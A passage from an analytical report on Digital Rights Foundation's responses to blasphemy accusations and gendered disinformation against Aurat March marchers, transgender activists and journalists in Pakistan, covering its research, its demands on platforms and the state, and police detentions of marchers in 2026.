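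DRF published little about the doctored video and the accusations of blasphemy. It held an online privacy conference on 9 and 10 March, while the false claims were spreading. DRF's *March 2021 Newsletter* (2021) covers the conference, a training session for home-based workers and several panels on which Dad spoke, including one on online violence against women in public life. It does not mention the video, the accusations or the threats. Basit's *DRF Cyber Harassment Helpline Annual Report 2021* (2022) has a chapter of case studies on journalists but none on the march, and a study that DRF published in 2024 mentions the affair in one sentence.

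DRF came closest to the subject that month in a briefing paper on how the media represent vulnerable groups. End Blasphemy Laws, an international coalition, says the paper describes how fear of a blasphemy accusation silences minorities in Pakistan.

DRF may have done more in private. Its helpline's work is confidential, Dad had helped to organise the Lahore march, and publicity could have endangered women who were in hiding. But others did the work that is documented. Digital Rights Monitor, which published Nadeem's account of the court cases, is easy to confuse with DRF but belongs to a separate organisation, Media Matters for Democracy.

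*Gendered Disinformation*, a 2025 article on Digital Rights Foundation's website, states that doctored images circulate after every march, and that each year participants deactivate their accounts because they fear violence over false allegations of blasphemy. Its account of yearly blasphemy allegations is hard to reconcile with Farieha Aziz's statement that opponents first used such allegations against the march in 2021.

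## DRF's later research and its demands on platforms and the state

DRF published much more about religious accusations after 2021 than during that year's crisis. Its 2024 studies concern transgender people and a woman journalist rather than Aurat March, but the abuse was similar. DRF's demands on platforms and the state draw on these studies and on its experience running the helpline.

### The 2024 study of attacks on transgender people

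Digital Rights Foundation's *Gendered Disinformation in South Asia Case Study* deals with a campaign that began in August 2022, when a TEDx event at a Lahore school withdrew its invitation to Mehrub Moiz Awan, a transgender doctor and activist. The campaign soon turned against a 2018 law on transgender rights. Opponents claimed the law legalised homosexuality and would let men into women's bathrooms and colleges. DRF did the study as part of a South Asian project run by Meedan, a nonprofit that makes fact-checking software.

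Two DRF staff members collected and annotated 196 social media items dating from 2020 to 2024. The study's percentages refer to the 43 items that targeted transgender people. The annotators judged 72% of these to be false or partly false and classed 77% as gendered disinformation. They judged that 39.5%, or 17 items, showed an intention to cause physical harm.

The 39.5% figure depends on an unusual coding rule. Annotators treated religious references as a sign of intended physical harm or of an immediate threat, because in Pakistan such references can amount to an accusation of blasphemy. The rule is a sensible way to identify dangerous posts, but it cannot show what the people posting wanted. Someone who repeats a religious insult may not expect anybody to act on it, so 39.5% is not the share of posts that called for violence.

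The study also cannot measure how common such posts are, and DRF does not claim that it can. Staff found the material through the helpline, other research and their own monitoring, and kept items that looked like possible disinformation or hate speech, so a high proportion of falsehoods is to be expected. To estimate prevalence, DRF would have needed something like a random sample of all posts about transgender people.

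This research discusses Aurat March only briefly. Around the time of the march, several posts claimed that transgender people had taken it over from women. DRF also noted that disinformation increased around the march and elections, but it gives no counts by date, so the size of the increase is unclear. Staff may also have found more because they were looking harder in those weeks.

### How an accusation can pass moderation

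Many of the abusive posts in the study mentioned "Qom-e-Lut", the people of Lot, whose story many Pakistanis understand as a condemnation of homosexuality. A Pakistani reader would take the phrase to mean that the person in the post was defying Islam, which is close to an accusation of blasphemy. But the post may contain no threat or obvious term of abuse, so a filter that searches for such words would miss it, and a moderator who didn't know the story might see only a religious remark. Some posts made the reference through pictures or background music, which a text filter can't detect.

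Banning the phrase would not solve the problem, and it would also block sermons, ordinary religious discussion and posts in which transgender people quote the abuse they have received. A moderator has to know who is using the phrase, whom they are using it against, and what has happened to other people after similar posts.

Other posts changed the spelling of key words. Some used "LGTV" instead of "LGBTQ", and others replaced a letter in the term's Urdu spelling. DRF suggests that users may have wanted to evade automated moderation, though it also reads the altered terms as mockery. It did not test whether the altered spellings evaded moderation, which it could have begun to do by comparing how often platforms removed posts with each spelling.

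DRF also looked for signs of coordination. A few accounts that led the campaign tagged one another and left supportive comments, which DRF thought "somewhat confirmed" that they were working together. This evidence is stronger than that for the "concerted campaign" of 2018 because DRF describes contact between accounts. However, it does not show that anyone was directing them, since people who share a cause often promote each other openly.

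DRF interviewed Awan and two other transgender public figures, Shahzadi Rai and Aradhiya. Aradhiya had once deleted all her social media accounts. Rai, a city councillor, said her family's address had appeared online and that clerics had come to her house and threatened her with acid. All three found the platforms' response badly inadequate. The helpline sent one company a list of hashtags and a senator's tweet urging supporters to protest outside mosques and upload a million videos against the law. The company replied, but the tweet was still up when DRF wrote the study.

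### A journalist on X, and the march every year

Nazir Masih, an elderly Christian accused of blasphemy, died after a mob attacked him in Sargodha in May 2024. A woman journalist blamed a far-right religious party on X, and its supporters turned on her. In *Gendered Online Hate in Pakistan*, Afzaal, Khan and colleagues (2024) collected 565 tweets about the dispute and kept 500 after cleaning. They found threatening language in 153 and gender-based hatred in 124. Of the roughly 309 tweets that mentioned the journalist directly, 127 contained threatening language and 111 contained gender-based hatred, both higher shares than in the full set.

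The researchers also found more gender-based hatred in tweets about her than in tweets about a male journalist who had commented on the same killing. This fits other accounts of the online abuse of women, but a comparison of one woman with one man can't separate the effect of gender from that of what each of them wrote. The researchers accept that the result is limited to this case. Their search tool could also reach back only seven days, so they may have missed much of the abuse.

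The party's supporters found a picture of the journalist in a skirt on Instagram and circulated it with sexist remarks, which recalls the marchers' experience in 2018 and 2019. Afzaal and colleagues note that such a picture may not break X's privacy rules, although in Pakistan it can discredit a woman or endanger her life. A moderator who looked only at the picture would miss this harm.

In a March 2025 magazine article for Digital Rights Foundation, Naurah Khurshid claims that doctored images and deactivated accounts follow every march. She does not say how many images or accounts, and the helpline's figures cannot provide these numbers.

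Khurshid adds that some YouTubers with audiences in the millions use sensational headlines, doctored pictures and false accusations to draw viewers to anti-feminist videos. She cites *Misinformation on YouTube*, a study by Amel Ghani for Media Matters for Democracy. If large channels make money from such videos, they have a reason to repeat the accusations every year around the march, whether or not anyone organises a campaign.

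Much of Khurshid's article is about deepfakes, but its examples are of politicians, not marchers. In one, AI-made pictures and videos showed Maryam Nawaz, the chief minister of Punjab, hugging the president of the United Arab Emirates, when the two had shaken hands.

### What DRF asks of platforms

*Digital Threats Against At-Risk Communities in Pakistan* (Baloch, 2026) contains DRF's most recent list of demands. It draws on 5,041 helpline cases from May 2024 to December 2025, 76 survey responses and five interviews. Its evidence is stronger on what callers need than on how platforms behave. The survey questions were mostly about the helpline's own service, and 92% of those who answered the question about risk said the helpline's support had reduced theirs. The complaints about slow platforms come largely from the interviews, and all five interviewees had been in contact with the helpline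 before.

*Inside Pakistan’s Digital Abuse Crisis* (2026), Digital Rights Foundation's press release for the report, refers in its headline to "thousands of cases of online violence against women". But the total of 5,041 cases includes complaints from men, who reported financial fraud 732 times. The difference between the sexes is clearer in reports of threats, of which 491 came from women and trans women and 89 from men.

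The table combines Baloch's demands with those in DRF's earlier publications.

| Demand | Harm it is meant to prevent |
|---|---|
| Emergency reporting with deadlines | A fake spreads widely before anyone reviews it |
| Limits on a post's spread during review | Removal comes too late to undo the damage |
| Moderators who know local languages and context | Coded threats and accusations look harmless |
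| Regular work with local organisations | Ordinary reports fail, and victims have nobody to turn to |

The events of 2021 support setting deadlines for platforms to respond. #HangAuratMarchers was trending three days after the doctored Karachi video appeared. In 2025, Facebook took an average of 5.4 days to answer DRF's escalated requests. At that pace, even if a trusted organisation had reported the video on the first day, Facebook would have answered only after the calls for hanging had begun.

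Baloch's deadlines would not cover everything that happened in 2021, however. They apply to impersonation, hacked accounts and the misuse of images, including edited pictures. An altered photograph of a marcher would qualify, but a false claim in words, such as the one about the French flag, might not. The omission of blasphemy accusations is surprising, because in Pakistan they can be more urgent than any of the listed problems.

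Meta's Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews the company's moderation decisions, has ruled on such an accusation. Before Pakistan's election of February 2024, an Instagram user posted a video that accused a candidate of unbelief. Meta's ordinary reviewers left it up, but its specialists later removed it because of the danger to the candidate. The Board upheld the removal in September 2024 and recommended that Meta tell users clearly not to accuse identifiable people of blasphemy where doing so could put them at risk. The ordinary reviewers' decision to leave the video up supports DRF's argument about context. Nighat Dad has sat on the Board since 2020, but the Board does not disclose which members decide a case, so it is unknown whether she took part in this one.

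### Slowing a post before anyone has judged it

The most ambitious demand is Baloch's proposal to limit a post's spread while a "credible" report is under review. A platform could leave the post up but stop recommending it, or make it harder to share, until a moderator decided. If the report proved wrong, the platform could restore the post's normal reach. This is milder than removal, and it would have helped in 2021, when the organisers spent two days trying to spread the real video more widely than a false one.

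But the organisers' opponents could have used the same tool against them. These opponents were numerous and angry, and many probably believed the real footage was blasphemous too. If enough of them had reported it, the platform might have slowed the spread of the correction along with the fake. Baloch does not discuss this risk, although she lists "algorithmic suppression" of human rights defenders among the threats her interviewees face.

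Much therefore depends on what makes a report credible. The number of reports would be a poor test because a hostile crowd can always file more. Relying on trusted organisations to report material would be harder to abuse, but it would give groups such as DRF considerable influence over what Pakistanis see, and women with no connection to such a group would have to wait. A short time limit and a notice to the person who posted the material would reduce the damage from mistakes.

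### Rules on paper and cuts to moderation

X's written rules already forbid much of what DRF complains about. Afzaal and colleagues say the attack on the journalist may have broken X's policies on harassment, hateful conduct, violent speech, and violent or hateful groups. The harassment policy notes that a post may seem harmful on its own but not once a moderator sees the wider conversation. DRF is more worried about posts whose threat is clear only to someone who knows the context. The policy also says that X sometimes needs to hear from the person targeted before it acts. That could be difficult for a marcher who has deactivated her account or gone into hiding.

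DRF's ten recommendations to X are mainly about enforcement. They include reviving the trusted partner programme, setting up a specialist team for gender-based abuse, submitting to independent audits and publishing error rates for automated moderation. DRF also wants cheaper access to data. The basic paid service cost $100 a month and covered only the previous week, which made it hard for a small organisation to check whether a campaign was coordinated.

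The companies have been moving away from what DRF asks of them. Even in the months before DRF lost its channel to X, the company left half of the cases DRF escalated unresolved. Khurshid also criticises X's withdrawal from the European Union's voluntary code on disinformation, and Meta's decision in 2025 to replace professional fact-checkers with notes written by users. The European code never protected Pakistanis directly, and Meta began its change in the United States, so the effect on Pakistan is uncertain. If Meta extended the change to Pakistan, the march could lose a useful defence, because professional fact-checkers did much of the work of disproving the claims of 2021 and volunteers may hesitate to defend someone accused of blasphemy.

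### Asking for help from agencies that may be a threat

DRF's first demand of the state concerns the quality of investigations. Awan hired a lawyer to bring a defamation case to the FIA's cybercrime wing and never heard back from the investigating officer. Rai dropped her own case because of pressure and too little support. According to Khurshid, the FIA received 1,200 complaints about deepfakes in 2023 and investigated only 12, yet it arrested people over fake content about Maryam Nawaz.

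Baloch wants the NCCIA, which has taken over this work, to adopt a standard procedure for receiving complaints, with clear deadlines. She wants its staff trained to handle gender-related cases and to preserve digital evidence without making victims relive the abuse. She also asks for a guarantee against retaliation, including leaks of complainants' data and its misuse for surveillance. Without one, a woman who reports a threat has to trust the agency with her private messages and perhaps her phone. Baloch does not say who would enforce the guarantee, and an agency's promise to police itself would probably not persuade women who already distrust it.

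DRF wants stronger enforcement from a state that it accuses of using PECA against critics. In early 2025 the government amended PECA to punish the spread of false information with up to three years in prison. Khurshid objects that the government did not consult digital rights groups, and that the vague wording lets it decide what is false. Yet she also writes that "effective and powerful legislation" is the only way to bring justice to victims of disinformation campaigns. If a law punished disinformation about the march, someone would have to decide what counts as disinformation. In 2021 a minister promised to investigate claims of blasphemy that fact-checkers had already disproved, so the marchers could not count on the government to decide in their favour.

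Penalties under the law can be severe. In January 2026 an Islamabad court sentenced two human rights lawyers, Imaan Mazari-Hazir and Hadi Ali Chattha, to 17 years in prison each over "anti-state" social media posts, according to a joint statement published by the International Commission of Jurists. The Supreme Court later suspended the sentences and granted bail, but the couple were still in detention in late September, according to IANS's *Global civil society outfits demand immediate release of human rights lawyers* (2026).

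DRF could reduce the tension by supporting enforcement only of narrow offences, such as threats, stalking and the misuse of intimate images, while opposing the law against spreading false information. Its publications lean towards this position but do not state it explicitly. Even then, the same officials would handle both kinds of case, so better training in digital evidence would make them more effective at both.

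### Police action against the march in 2026

Organisers had more reason to be wary of the police after 8 March 2026, when officers in Islamabad detained 44 people, 25 men and 19 women, as the march was about to begin. Police sources quoted in Dawn's *Dozens of Aurat March activists, participants detained by police in Islamabad* (2026) said that the march had no permit and that a ban on gatherings was in force. They added that the management of the Red Mosque had vowed to stop the march, and that arresting the marchers was therefore the better way to prevent a clash. In 2020 the police had let both sides gather and failed to stop the stone-throwing, but this time they detained the people under threat.

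The police confiscated phones, and a detainee told Global Voices that officers had pressed them to promise not to take part again (*Authorities push back against International Women’s Day march in Pakistan*, 2026). Another, Mavra Bari, described 12 hours in a cramped cell to Dawn (*Shrinking space for dissent*, 2026). The police released all 44 by the next day, when organisers and rights groups accused officers of manhandling and threats (*Islamabad police release Aurat March activists a day after detention*, Dawn, 2026). Dawn also reported that a minister defended the arrests in the National Assembly, saying that organisers in Karachi and Lahore had called off their marches and that those in Islamabad should have done the same.

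On 5 May police in Karachi detained seven activists outside the press club, where they had planned to demand a permit for their own march. The seven included the dancer Sheema Kermani and Shahzadi Rai, whom DRF had interviewed for its 2024 study. The provincial home minister soon ordered their release, according to Dawn's *Police release Aurat March activists after brief detention in Karachi* (2026). The next day the Sindh government suspended three police officers, The News reported in *Sindh govt suspends three police officers over manhandling of Aurat March activists* (2026). Zahid's *Demands for gender justice merge with the right to protest* (2026) reports that the march went ahead on Mother's Day.

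*Not allowed to march* (Imran, 2026) discusses the detentions together with online campaigns against the organisers and the growing difficulty of getting permits. These pressures fell on the same people, but the police cited the missing permit, the ban on gatherings and the risk of a clash as reasons for the Islamabad arrests, and did not connect them to online abuse. DRF's press release of 14 May, nine days after the Karachi detentions, criticises the cybercrime agencies but does not mention the arrests.

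### Which demands have been met

DRF has made some progress with platforms. Meta and TikTok answer its escalated requests, and DRF arranged a meeting between Meta and members of the transgender community, who left dissatisfied. Neither company appears to have accepted a fixed deadline or agreed to limit the spread of posts under review. In December 2024, DRF was still asking X to restore the channel it had lost in 2023.

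The state has done less. DRF asked for better-trained investigators in 2019, when marchers were complaining to the FIA, and again in 2025 and 2026. Complaints now go to a new agency, which still usually expects victims to appear in person. In 2019 DRF also wanted PECA to cover trolling and mass harassment. The government amended the law in 2025, but the change DRF describes is a new penalty for false information, which DRF opposes.
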